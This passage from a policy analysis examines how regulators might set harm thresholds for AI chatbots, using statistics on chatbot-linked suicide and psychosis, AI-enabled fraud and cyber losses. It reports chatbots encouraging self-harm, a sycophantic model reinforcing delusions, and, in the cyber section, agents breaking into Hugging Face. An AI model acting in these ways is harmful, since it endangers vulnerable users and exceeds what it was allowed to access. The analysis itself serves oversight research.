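Their first data came from VAERS, the US database of reported vaccine side effects. Young men have a higher risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The researchers replayed the 2021 myocarditis reports in order, grouped by age and sex. With β set to 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18–29 after 61 reports, on 23 March, and boys aged 12–17 after 241, on 8 May. With β set to 3, it took 80 reports for the men and 302 for the boys. This was possibly less data than doctors needed at the time, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for.

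The second, harder experiment used about 183,000 US mortgage applicants from 2019 and 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. Applicants counted as harmed if a lender refused them even though their debts were low for their income. No complaints database existed, so Dai and colleagues simulated three patterns of reporting. In the first, everyone who was refused complained. In the second, people with healthy finances complained most. In the third, they complained least, so many complaints did not reflect real harm.

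With the threshold β at 1.2, the betting test needed an average of 403 to 638 reports, depending on the pattern, to flag its first group, which had a true risk 1.65 to 1.70 times the average. With β at 1.8, it needed 4,629 to 16,425 reports, so the delay depended heavily on the threshold. The quickest of the three tests, which relies on a large-sample approximation, was less reliable. With β at 1.6 and misleading complaints, the groups it flagged first had an average risk only 1.05 times the norm.

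For a cumulative trigger, the method has one big advantage over Wald's test. If publicity makes everyone 20% more likely to report, each group's share of the reports stays the same, so the method raises no alarm. Publicity about one group could still cause a false alarm. Suppose teenagers are 10% of users and send 10% of reports. If news coverage doubles their reporting, their share rises to 18%, which is enough to flag them at a β of 1.5 once enough reports arrive.

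The same feature prevents the test from detecting harm that is spread evenly across users. If a new model tripled the risk for every user, all the shares would stay the same. The test could therefore support, for example, suspending a product for teenagers, but not a halt based on total harm. The test would also require the ages of a chatbot's users, which the company may not know.

### False alarms and missed harm

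A regulator would have to monitor many products for many kinds of harm. Suppose there are 1,000 combinations of product and harm, and 10 of them involve a real rise like the one from 100 reports a month to 120. With a power of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%, running Wald's test once on each combination would produce about 8 true alarms and 10 false ones, so more than half of the alarms would be false.

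Drug regulators reduce the number with simple filters. In EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected drug reactions, a signal counted as relevant only if it had at least three cases, an estimated risk ratio of 2 or more and a lower confidence limit above 1, according to *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*. Such a filter would discard all 10 real problems in this example, because their risk ratio is only 1.2.

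The regulator could instead use a Bonferroni correction, which would cut the false alarm rate for each combination to 0.001%. The alarm level would rise from 4.38 to 11.3, and the tests would take about six months to detect a real problem instead of 2.3. False alarms would almost disappear, but the delay would mean about 5,900 more victims across the 8 problems that the tests detect, or roughly 590 for each false alarm avoided. This estimate assumes that one victim in ten reports, so 20 extra reports a month represent 200 extra victims.

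A higher alarm threshold would be a very poor choice if an alarm only required an official to remove duplicates and ask the company for its usage figures. It could be a good choice if an alarm took a product away from 100 million people, some of whom may depend on it in a crisis. A regulator could therefore open an investigation at a lower threshold and consider restricting the product only if the score reached the higher one and the excess remained after checks for publicity and confounding.

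## Chatbot-linked self-harm: what the figures can and cannot show

Suicide is the most serious harm that people attribute to chatbots, and one of the hardest to measure, because many users would die by suicide even if chatbots didn't exist, and people who are already suicidal have a reason to talk to a chatbot about it. Most discussions of the problem start from figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT in October 2025.

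### What OpenAI counted

About 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

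Later papers sometimes merge the two categories. Gomez and colleagues, for example, report that 0.07% of users, or around 500,000 people, have risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation. That figure leaves out most of the suicide category. OpenAI notes that some users show more than one kind of risk, so the combined share is between 0.15% and 0.22%, two to three times what Gomez and colleagues report.

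OpenAI produced these numbers by writing detailed descriptions of how each kind of distress appears in conversation, asking outside clinicians to review them, and using a detection system to flag conversations that matched. Rare conditions are difficult to count this way. Suppose 1,000 users in a million are planning suicide, and the system catches 900 of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It would flag about 1,900 people, more than half of them by mistake, and the reported share would be 0.19% instead of the true 0.1%. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives, but it gives no error rates. It also warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, so a rise to 0.20% next year might only reflect a better detector.

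More fundamentally, the figures measure distress among users rather than harm caused by the chatbot. A man whom ChatGPT persuades to call his sister counts the same as a man whose plans it encourages, so the 0.15% might not change even if ChatGPT talked every suicidal user out of suicide.

OpenAI estimates that its 2025 safeguards cut ChatGPT's rate of poor responses about self-harm and suicide by 65%, but it doesn't give the starting rate. If 10% of the 1.2 million people got a poor response each week before the safeguards, that number fell from 120,000 to 42,000. If 1% did, it fell from 12,000 to 4,200.

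A weekly share also doesn't give a yearly total. The 1.2 million people might be the same every week, or they might be different each week, which would make 62 million in a year.

ChatGPT has since grown. It had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and 1.2 billion by November, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). With 1.2 billion users, the 2025 shares would mean 1.8 million and 840,000 people a week. These are only rough estimates, because OpenAI has changed both its models and its safeguards since the shares were measured.

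Survey questions address harm more directly. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports a survey of 3,466 US adolescents, 14.7% of whom said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That is about a hundred times OpenAI's suicide figure, but the two don't conflict, because the survey relied on teenagers' accounts of what chatbots had written to them, while OpenAI looked at what ChatGPT users of all ages wrote in a single week.

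### How many deaths to expect anyway

About 9 people in every 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million users died by suicide at that rate and ChatGPT had no effect on them, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year, or 1,400 a week.

Many of these deaths would follow distressing conversations by coincidence alone. If a tenth of the 72,000 people had mentioned their suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, 7,200 deaths a year would follow such conversations even if ChatGPT caused none of them. A transcript in which a chatbot encourages someone to die is evidence of a serious fault whatever the baseline is, but the number of such transcripts that reach the press is almost useless for estimating the number of excess deaths.

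If ChatGPT raised the risk by 1%, there would be 720 extra deaths a year. That is more than 14 times SB 53's threshold of 50, though the deaths would not come from a single incident. Could anyone detect the increase?

Chance alone makes the yearly number of deaths vary. If deaths are independent events, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the expected number. For 72,000 expected deaths that is about 268, so the total would be within about 530 of 72,000 in 95% of years. An excess of 720 is larger than that, and a regulator who knew the baseline exactly would see a total above the 95% range in about three years out of four.

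Nobody knows the baseline anywhere near that precisely. If the true rate were 9.1 per 100,000 instead of 9.0, the expected number of deaths would rise by 800, which is more than the 720 the regulator is looking for. Suicide rates also often change by a few per cent from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to chatbots. A 3% fall in the general rate would mean 2,160 fewer deaths and would hide the 720.

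The answer also depends heavily on which population's suicide rate is used. In the introduction to *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put US suicides in 2023 at about 49,000, or roughly 14.4 per 100,000 people.

| Weekly users | Suicides per 100,000 a year | Expected deaths a year | Extra deaths from a 1% rise |
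|---|---|---|---|
| 800 million | 9 (world) | 72,000 | 720 |
| 1.2 billion | 9 (world) | 108,000 | 1,080 |
| 1.2 billion | 14.4 (US) | 173,000 | 1,730 |

Switching from the world rate to the US rate adds 65,000 expected deaths, 60 times the size of the effect. A correct rate for ChatGPT would be a weighted average across countries, ages and sexes, and the weights keep changing. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes a user base that is becoming more global and diverse. The baseline also rises with the number of users. A regulator would expect 81,000 deaths a year from February's 900 million users and 108,000 from November's 1.2 billion, without any change in risk.

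### Users are not the general population

Even a rate matched on country, age and sex could easily be wrong, because people choose whether to use a chatbot and what to use it for. Regular ChatGPT users might be healthier or better off than other people of the same age. Suppose that without ChatGPT their suicide rate would be 10% below the world rate, or 64,800 deaths a year among the 800 million users, and that ChatGPT raises their risk by 5%. About 68,000 would then die each year, 3,240 of them because of ChatGPT. A regulator who compared that total with the 72,000 deaths expected at the world rate would wrongly conclude that ChatGPT saves lives.

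Among people who use chatbots for emotional support, the bias probably goes the other way. Gawel (2026) reports in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have turned to it for help with their mental health, including almost half of those in severe psychological distress. This group would have more suicides than average even if the chatbot helped every one of them. Distress can also come before heavy use. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a large longitudinal study that found depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI.

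Studies of psychosis face a similar problem with young adults. According to RAND data in Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*, 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice. Psychosis is also most likely to begin at those ages, so many people will have a first episode soon after they start confiding in a chatbot, whether or not the chatbot contributes to it.

### What doctors have recorded

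Medical records are more direct evidence of harm than usage figures because a clinician has examined the patient. The largest study of such records so far is *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients from December 2022 to April 2026 for AI-related keywords, then read the notes of the matching patients who had a diagnosed psychotic disorder. They found 28 patients, or 0.013% of the 215,712, whose chatbot use had made their psychosis worse.

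In 18 of the 28 cases, the chatbot had amplified symptoms that the patient already had. It had apparently set off psychosis in a previously healthy person in only three cases. Most of the patients had been ill before, as 25 had taken psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital.

Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients who had used AI harmlessly. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people early in the illness may be especially vulnerable. That is plausible, but doctors may also be more inclined to blame a chatbot when they are trying to explain a first episode than when a patient has had schizophrenia for ten years.

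The researchers also point out that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model with the sycophancy problem, in May 2024. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the later period makes up more than half of the study, and both chatbot use and doctors' awareness of the issue grew during it. As Bergson and colleagues say, their design can't establish causation.

However, they say that their 0.013% converges with OpenAI's figures of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. It's hard to see why these figures should converge, since the first is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, the second is a share of ordinary users in one week, and the third is a share of messages. The Vanderbilt figure is probably also a large undercount, because a case appears only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and the doctor wrote it down.

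In a similar, slightly earlier study, psychiatrists in Denmark searched the notes of 53,974 patients in one region for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings, and found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them. Eleven of these had delusions and six were suicidal or had harmed themselves. Aarhus University's *New research* reports a clear increase in such entries over time. The rise could reflect more harm, more chatbot use, or more doctors asking about chatbot use.

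Neither study compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, so neither can provide a relative risk or an attributable fraction. They do establish that clinicians see cases in which a chatbot appears to have made things worse, which justifies further investigation, much as early reports of a drug's side effects do. Even when doctors know a patient well, it can be unclear how much the chatbot contributed. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, describes the chatbot as one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

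### Testing the chatbots directly

Researchers can avoid the problem of who uses chatbots by testing the chatbots directly. In March 2026, Cantor and colleagues put 30 questions related to suicide to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. Clinicians had rated how risky each question would be to answer. The researchers asked each chatbot every question 100 times through the consumer app and 100 times through the API, which other companies use to build the model into their products, for a total of 30,000 replies.

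They then measured how often the chatbots gave a direct answer instead of refusing or only pointing to a crisis line. For the highest-risk questions, the consumer apps answered directly 4.6% of the time and the APIs 24.8% of the time. For the next-highest risk category, the rates were 48.4% and 80.1%.

A direct answer can be a good one. When someone asks for advice about their own suicidal thoughts, a reply with a helpline number and some practical steps counts as direct, while a flat refusal doesn't. The overall rate of direct answers, 69.8%, is therefore a poor measure of safety, and only the results for the riskiest questions are worrying. Those results matter for a halt because, if a regulator suspended the ChatGPT app, some users might move to smaller apps built on an API with fewer safeguards.

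The audit also tested single questions, whereas the serious cases tend to involve long relationships. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis while using the chatbot compulsively, losing sleep and withdrawing from other people. A chatbot could answer each question acceptably and still contribute to this. OpenAI has built tests from long conversations that it chose because its models were likely to fail in them. It reports that its latest models in October 2025 stayed over 95% reliable in these tests, which still leaves failures in up to 5% of such conversations. Outside researchers can't easily test conversations that last for months.

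Safeguards outside the conversation can fail too. In October 2026 the *Los Angeles Times* covered a report that ChatGPT's suicide safeguards for teenagers had failed to alert parents (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). The same month, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

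All of these tests measure the product's behaviour, which a regulator could observe every week without waiting for deaths to occur. But they can't show how many deaths a given failure rate would cause.

### Evidence of benefit

Chatbots may also prevent some deaths, but the evidence for this has similar weaknesses. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 US adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used a chatbot made for mental health support. Within 10 weeks, depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations, a large effect by the usual conventions, and anxiety fell by 0.79, a nearly large one. However, the study had no control group, and people who sign up for help when they feel especially bad often improve without it. More than half of the participants (57.2%) were in a group that didn't respond. Some of the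 researchers worked for Slingshot AI, which develops AI for mental health.

*GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025) reports a randomised trial, which supplies the missing control group. Researchers assigned 60 Afghan women to GPT-4, GPT-4 with instructions to be a supportive listener, or a waiting list. Anxiety and depression fell further when the chatbot's language style was closer to the woman's own. With about 20 women in each group, a trial like this can detect only fairly large changes in mood. It is far too small to detect a change in suicides, because at the world rate 60 people would have to be followed for nearly two centuries before one suicide was likely.

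In the Danish records, the psychiatrists found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example for companionship or to understand their illness, as well as the 38 whom chatbots might have harmed. They would have missed the 32 if they had searched only for harm. Subtracting one number from the other would be a mistake, because one patient feeling less lonely doesn't cancel out another's delusions.

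### Gross or net harm

A trigger could count every death to which a chatbot contributes, or it could subtract the deaths the chatbot prevents. Suppose ChatGPT causes 1,000 suicides a year and prevents 1,500. The first method would count 1,000 deaths, while the second would show a net 500 lives saved.

Only the net figure matters for a decision to shut the whole product down, and in this case withdrawing ChatGPT would lead to 500 more deaths a year. The withdrawal might also do other damage. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts how Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT and not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Without the chatbot, she might have told one of them or nobody. A regulator who shut down a chatbot would be guessing whether the people who confide in it would turn to someone else.

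If the response is to fix a fault, the gross figure is the better guide. A hospital can't excuse a faulty ventilator even if it saves far more patients than it kills, because the hospital could repair it and go on saving the others. Similarly, if OpenAI could prevent 800 of the 1,000 deaths by changing how ChatGPT handles long conversations, the 1,500 lives ChatGPT saves are no reason to leave the fault alone. The people harmed are also different from those helped, and they didn't agree to the exchange.

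A product that saves lives overall can still do more harm than good in one group. Suppose that ChatGPT causes 900 deaths and prevents 1,500 among adults, while among minors it causes 150 and prevents 50. Halting it for everyone would lead to 500 more deaths overall, but halting it only for minors would lead to 100 fewer. A regulator could therefore reasonably open an investigation and require a fix based on gross harm, but halt deployment based on net harm, calculated separately for each group.

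The gross harm from chatbots and their net effect are difficult to measure together because each kind of available data captures only one of them. Excess deaths in a population reflect the net effect. Case reports mostly capture gross harm, since someone who decides not to die after talking to a chatbot rarely appears in any record.

### The data that would settle the matter

The best evidence would come from matching each person's chatbot use to death and hospital records. A study could compare the suicide rates of light and heavy users with similar medical histories, and check whether heavy use began before or after they became ill. AI companies hold the conversations, while governments and hospitals hold the death and hospital records. Joining them would require legal authority, a way to identify account holders, and probably an independent body to match the records without showing either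 side the other's data.

On a smaller scale, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to compare the chat logs of patients with mental illness against their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Researchers could learn how a crisis develops, and perhaps which warning signs a company could detect. To estimate how much chatbots raise the risk, they would also need records from people who never became ill.

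A company could also test a new safeguard on a random half of its users, but detecting an effect on suicides would take an enormous number of users. If a chatbot had 100 million US users, about 14,400 of them would die by suicide each year at the national rate. With about 7,200 deaths expected in each half, a year-long trial would reliably detect only a difference of at least 340 or so deaths, roughly 5%. It would very probably miss the effect of a safeguard that prevented 1% of suicides.

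Two changes would make such a trial more sensitive. One is to count hospital visits for self-harm, which are much more common than suicides. If there were ten visits for every death, the same trial could detect a change of about 1.5%. The other is to study only the people at highest risk, assigning each of them at random when the company's system first flags one of their conversations. Suppose the system flagged a million users during the year and 3,000 of them would otherwise die. With 1,500 deaths expected in each half, the trial could detect a difference of about 150 deaths, less than half the smallest difference the trial of all users could detect.

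Short-lived faults are much harder to study. OpenAI began to withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o update after three days. At the global suicide rate, about 370 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would have died by suicide in that time even without the update. The update would have had to cause nearly 40 more deaths, a rise of 10%, for the total to be distinguishable from chance variation.

Companies may not know the answer themselves. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. Even companies with better monitoring couldn't easily pool their results, because they count different things. Gomez and colleagues note that OpenAI's signs of mental health emergencies overlap only partly with the "disempowerment potential" that Anthropic measures,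 and recommend agreeing on standard categories before anyone sets a tolerance.

Until somebody links the records, a trigger based on deaths would be nearly unusable for any effect of a few per cent, even though an effect that size could kill thousands of people a year. A regulator could instead set a limit on the chatbot's behaviour, such as a maximum share of flagged suicidal users who receive a response that clinicians judge dangerous. Clinicians would sometimes disagree about this. In OpenAI's own tests, they agreed with one another 71–77% of the time about whether a response was desirable. But a company could calculate that share of users every week from data it already has, and an inspector could check a sample.

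## AI-enabled fraud and cyber losses: large totals with uncertain causes

Unlike chatbot-linked self-harm, fraud has large and fairly precise official totals, but governments and banks know much less about how much of the fraud depended on AI.

### What the official totals record

Losses reported by the public to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center rose from $16.6 billion in 2024 to $20.9 billion in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Fraud made up $17.7 billion of the 2025 total. The FBI also labelled some complaints as "AI related" for the first time. These 22,364 complaints, out of about a million, accounted for $893 million in losses, or 4.3% of the total.

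The FBI applies the label to any complaint that mentions AI. A call from a cloned voice qualifies, but so would a fake investment fund that promised profits from an AI trading program, even if the fraudsters used no AI. It also leaves out victims who never realised that a chatbot had written the messages they received. AI-related investment scams cost $632 million, while all investment scams cost more than $8 billion, and the FBI concludes from this gap that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. The FBI may be right, but the gap isn't evidence for its conclusion, because it would look the same if most of the scams involved no AI.

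The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, announced about $16 billion in reported fraud losses for 2025, up about 25% ($15.9 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*). It attributed $3.5 billion of this to scammers who impersonated someone else, but did not mention AI. The FTC's database draws on nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, so adding its total to the FBI's could count some losses twice.

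In Britain, criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in 2025, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, separates unauthorised fraud, such as purchases with stolen card details, from authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick customers into sending the money themselves. It sorts the second kind by type of scam and by where the scam began, such as online or by phone, but neither classification shows whether criminals used AI.

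The claims about AI in UK Finance's report come mainly from a foreword by its sponsors, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud-detection technology. News coverage can easily overstate AI's role. IBTimes UK's *What Is a Deepfake?* (2026), for example, labelled the £1.28 billion figure "AI-driven payment fraud in the UK", as if AI had driven all of it.

### The break-even share

California's SB 53 sets its financial threshold at $1 billion. Dividing that by a year's losses gives the share of those losses that AI would have to account for to reach the threshold. This calculation ignores SB 53's other conditions, which a year of separate frauds would not meet.

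To reach $1 billion, AI-related losses would have had to make up 6.0% of the FBI's total for 2024, but only 4.8% of its larger total for 2025. Losses in AI-related complaints were $893 million, so a 12% increase would be enough. Total reported losses grew by 26% in 2025, so the AI-related figure could plausibly pass $1 billion in 2026, even if only because more victims mention AI.

Many victims never report their losses. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, estimates that online scams and crimes cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025, about seven times what the FBI recorded. Its estimate for AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion, is also about seven times the FBI's figure. If the group applied the same multiplier to both, the $6.3 billion adds no new evidence about AI and has all the weaknesses of the FBI's label.

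The table gives the British total as about $1.7 billion, using the dollar conversion in PYMNTS's *UK APP Fraud Jumps 19% as Scammers Abuse Online Platforms*.

| Total | Annual losses | Break-even AI share |
|---|---|---|
| FBI, all internet crime, 2024 | $16.6 billion | 6.0% |
| FBI, all internet crime, 2025 | $20.9 billion | 4.8% |
| FBI, fraud only, 2025 | $17.7 billion | 5.7% |
| FTC, all reported fraud, 2025 | $15.9 billion | 6.3% |
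| UK Finance, payment fraud, 2025 | $1.7 billion | 59% |
| Consumer Federation of America, estimate with unreported losses, 2025 | $148.2 billion | 0.7% |

The break-even share therefore ranges from under 1% to well over half, depending on whose losses are counted and whether estimates of unreported losses are included. If AI accounted for 10% of fraud in both countries, the American total would pass the threshold and the British one would not. A tolerance would make more sense as an amount per person. It should also be based on losses that have already happened. A consultancy's forecast of AI fraud could help officials plan, but it could not show that losses had passed the threshold.

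### Present, cheaper or necessary

Even perfect records of which criminals used AI would not show how much fraud AI caused. AI can be merely present in a fraud, make it cheaper to commit, or enable a fraud that would not have happened otherwise.

Suppose a gang employs 20 people, each of whom keeps up conversations with 50 targets. One target in 100 falls for the fraud and loses $100,000, so the gang takes $1 million from 10 people. The gang then starts using a chatbot to draft messages, which lets each worker handle 100 targets, and it takes $2 million from 20 people. The gang used AI in all 20 frauds, and it reduced the labor each one took, but only half of the $2 million depended on AI because the gang would have stolen the other half without it.

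If the gang instead sacked half its workers and kept the same number of targets, it would still take $1 million. The gang would again use AI in every fraud, and each one would be cheaper to commit, but it could have committed them all without AI, so the public would be no worse off than before.

This second possibility may roughly describe the largest category of American losses. Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI attributes it largely to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run the scams. Those organisations could replace many of their captives with chatbots. AI would then be involved in nearly all of the losses, even if the total stayed the same.

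The choice between these definitions can determine whether the total passes $1 billion. Suppose AI was present in 40% of the $17.7 billion in fraud losses the FBI reported, made the fraud cheaper in 25%, and was necessary for 3%. The totals would be $7.1 billion, $4.4 billion and $531 million. Only the last is excess harm, which premise 2 requires. AI can also increase the amount stolen in a fraud that would have happened anyway. If a victim would have lost $50,000 to an ordinary scam but loses $80,000 to one that uses a fake video, the excess is $30,000.

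Cheaper fraud still matters for the future because it attracts more criminals. But the number of frauds in which criminals used AI would rise as AI spread through office work, much as the number involving email once did.

### What losses would have been without AI

Another way to estimate the excess is to compare recent losses with those from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The FBI recorded losses of $4.2 billion in 2020, $6.9 billion in 2021 and $10.3 billion in 2022. The estimate depends almost entirely on how one assumes losses would have changed after 2022 without AI.

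If losses had stayed at their 2022 level, the 2025 baseline would be $10.6 billion below reported losses, and AI-caused losses would exceed $1 billion even if AI accounted for less than a tenth of that excess. If losses had kept rising by about $3 billion a year, their average increase from 2020 to 2022, the baseline would be $19.5 billion and the excess $1.4 billion. If they had kept growing by 49% a year, as they did in 2022, the baseline would be $34 billion and there would be no excess. Reported losses have grown more slowly in percentage terms since chatbots became widely available.

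The British figures are even weaker evidence of a large excess. Payment fraud cost £1.31 billion in 2021, slightly more than in 2025, and averaged £1.24 billion a year from 2020 to 2022. The 2025 total was only about £36 million above that average, before adjusting for inflation. AI may still have caused much more than £36 million of fraud, because banks have strengthened their defences since 2022 and losses might have fallen without AI.

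The latest British figures are more worrying. Authorised push payment fraud cost £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, and the number of cases rose by 25%, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Unauthorised losses fell by 2%, so the increase came from scams that rely on persuading people, which is where a chatbot should help criminals most. This is consistent with a growing role for AI, but also with criminals switching to persuasion because banks had made cards and accounts harder to attack.

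### Whether AI makes scams more successful

AI could increase fraud by letting criminals approach more people or by making each approach more likely to work. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin claim that it does both. To test whether each approach is more likely to work, researchers need to know how many people criminals approached and how many paid, but complaints come almost entirely from people who noticed the scam or lost money.

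The FBI's data don't clearly show that AI makes scams more damaging. Complaints that mention AI have an average loss of about $40,000, compared with $20,700 for all complaints. But investment scams, which tend to cause very large losses, make up 19% of the AI-related complaints and only 7% of the others. Comparisons between complaints of the same type give mixed results.

| Type of fraud | Average loss, complaints mentioning AI | Average loss, all complaints |
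|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | $224,100 | $123,000 |
| Investment | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Tech support | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Romance and other confidence scams | $30,400 | $40,100 |

Business email compromise usually means tricking a company into sending money to a criminal's account. Its average in the first column comes from only 135 complaints, so a few very large thefts could explain the difference. People who lose more may also write longer complaints, which would make them more likely to mention AI. In tech support and romance scams, the complaints that mention AI involve smaller losses than average.

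British data allow a rough check on how often scams succeed. BioCatch recorded 62% more scam attempts in 2025 at nine financial institutions, while UK Finance recorded 7% more cases of authorised push payment fraud. If both figures covered the same customers, the share of attempts that succeeded would have fallen by about a third. That would suggest AI, if it was responsible, helped criminals send more messages without making each one more convincing. The figures don't cover exactly the same customers, though, and BioCatch's count could have risen partly because its software got better at spotting attempts.

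British losses to scams that impersonate a bank or the police fell in 2025 to £55.5 million, the lowest since 2020, and losses to scams that impersonate a chief executive fell to £5.6 million. They fell even though voice cloning should be especially useful for impersonating a boss, a bank or a relative. In the United States, reported losses to imposter scams have nearly tripled since 2020. Criminals can use the same voice-cloning tools in both countries, so the difference probably has more to do with defences and reporting than with AI. British banks check whether the name on an account matches the person the customer means to pay, and UK Finance says such checks can catch this kind of fraud early.

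The best-known use of voice cloning is a call that imitates a family member in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these "distress" scams in 2025, less than 1% of the FBI's total for AI-related losses. A proper test of whether AI makes scams more effective would send volunteers harmless imitation scams, randomly assigning each volunteer one made with AI or one made by a person, and compare response rates. Even then, the results would apply only to the scams and people tested.

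### Cyber losses are harder to count

Official totals for attacks on computer systems are much smaller. The FBI counts five kinds of crime as cyber threats: data breaches, ransomware (which locks a victim's files until they pay), other malicious software, networks of hijacked computers, and the theft of phone numbers. Together they cost victims $518 million in 2025. Even if AI had caused every attack, the total would fall short of $1 billion, so the break-even calculation has no solution.

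Only $6.3 million of the $518 million came from complaints that mention AI, and none of that was from ransomware. This is very weak evidence that criminals weren't using AI. A fraud victim may have heard the cloned voice, but a company that finds its files locked usually doesn't know how the attackers wrote their software.

The losses are also badly understated. The FBI's ransomware figure is only $32 million for more than 3,600 complaints, because it normally leaves out lost business, staff time, damaged equipment and the cost of specialists to repair the system. Some victims report no loss. If the average victim's full costs were about $277,000, ransomware alone would have cost $1 billion. Insurers could supply some of the missing amounts, since companies must put a dollar figure on lost business when they claim for it. But insurers' records cover only customers who bought that kind of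 insurance.

The largest thefts may not appear in these categories either. In February 2025 the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, an amount almost three times the year's total for all five cyber threats. A single theft can therefore exceed SB 53's financial threshold, but the act would apply only if a frontier model had materially contributed in one of the ways the act lists.

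Companies may also have to pay to fix software flaws even if no attack ever happens. Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in a program that 200,000 companies use, and each company spends 10 hours installing and testing the fix, at $100 an hour. The total cost would be $200 million, and five such flaws in a year would cost $1 billion.

Only part of this is harm from AI. The flaw was already there, and the companies are safer once they have fixed it. If attackers would have found it a year later, AI only brought the expense forward. The harm comes from rushing the fix, which leads to extra overtime and to systems that fail because nobody had time to test it. Companies rush because attackers with AI may find the same flaw within days.

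A model that breaks into a simulated network in a test has shown that it could cause losses, but it has not caused any. Even a real break-in, such as the one by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, can be alarming mainly because of the ability it reveals. Regulators may have good reason to act on such evidence before anyone loses money, but they should not count it towards realised losses.

### Many small attacks or one shared flaw

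Cyber losses can build up slowly, as fraud losses do, but they can also arrive all at once because thousands of organisations rely on the same software. The FBI's 2025 alerts include one about attackers who combined several flaws in Ivanti software and another about criminal groups that broke into organisations' accounts on Salesforce, a widely used business platform. Neither title mentions AI, but the alerts show how one product can expose many organisations to the same attackers.

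The difference matters for a trigger. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million to an attack in a given year. If the attacks are independent, about 100 companies will be hit in an average year, and total losses will be between about $80 million and $120 million in 95% of years. Officials could set a tolerance of, say, $130 million and notice quite quickly if AI was making attacks more common.

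Now suppose all 10,000 companies use the same program, and there is a 1% chance each year that attackers exploit a flaw in it to hit every one of them. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but most years have no losses and the year of the attack has $10 billion. There is a 90% chance that 10 years of records would show no losses. A trigger based on past losses would go off only after the $10 billion had been lost.

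If the attackers struck all 10,000 companies over one weekend, the harm would be much closer to a single event than to diffuse harm. It could meet SB 53's definition if an AI agent had found the flaw and carried out the attack by itself.

For shared flaws, a useful trigger would measure danger before losses occur. It could compare how fast AI models find serious flaws with how fast organisations fix them. If models found 500 a month in widely used software and organisations fixed only 300, the backlog would grow by 2,400 in a year. A regulator could restrict access to the most capable models until the backlog shrank. The count would need to weight each flaw by its danger, because 100 flaws in obscure programs may matter less than one in software that runs hospitals.

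### What AI prevents

Banks and security teams also use AI to prevent losses, and a fair estimate of net harm would subtract those losses. British banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal. UK Finance doesn't report how much of this was due to AI, so the losses prevented are as hard to attribute to AI as the losses suffered.

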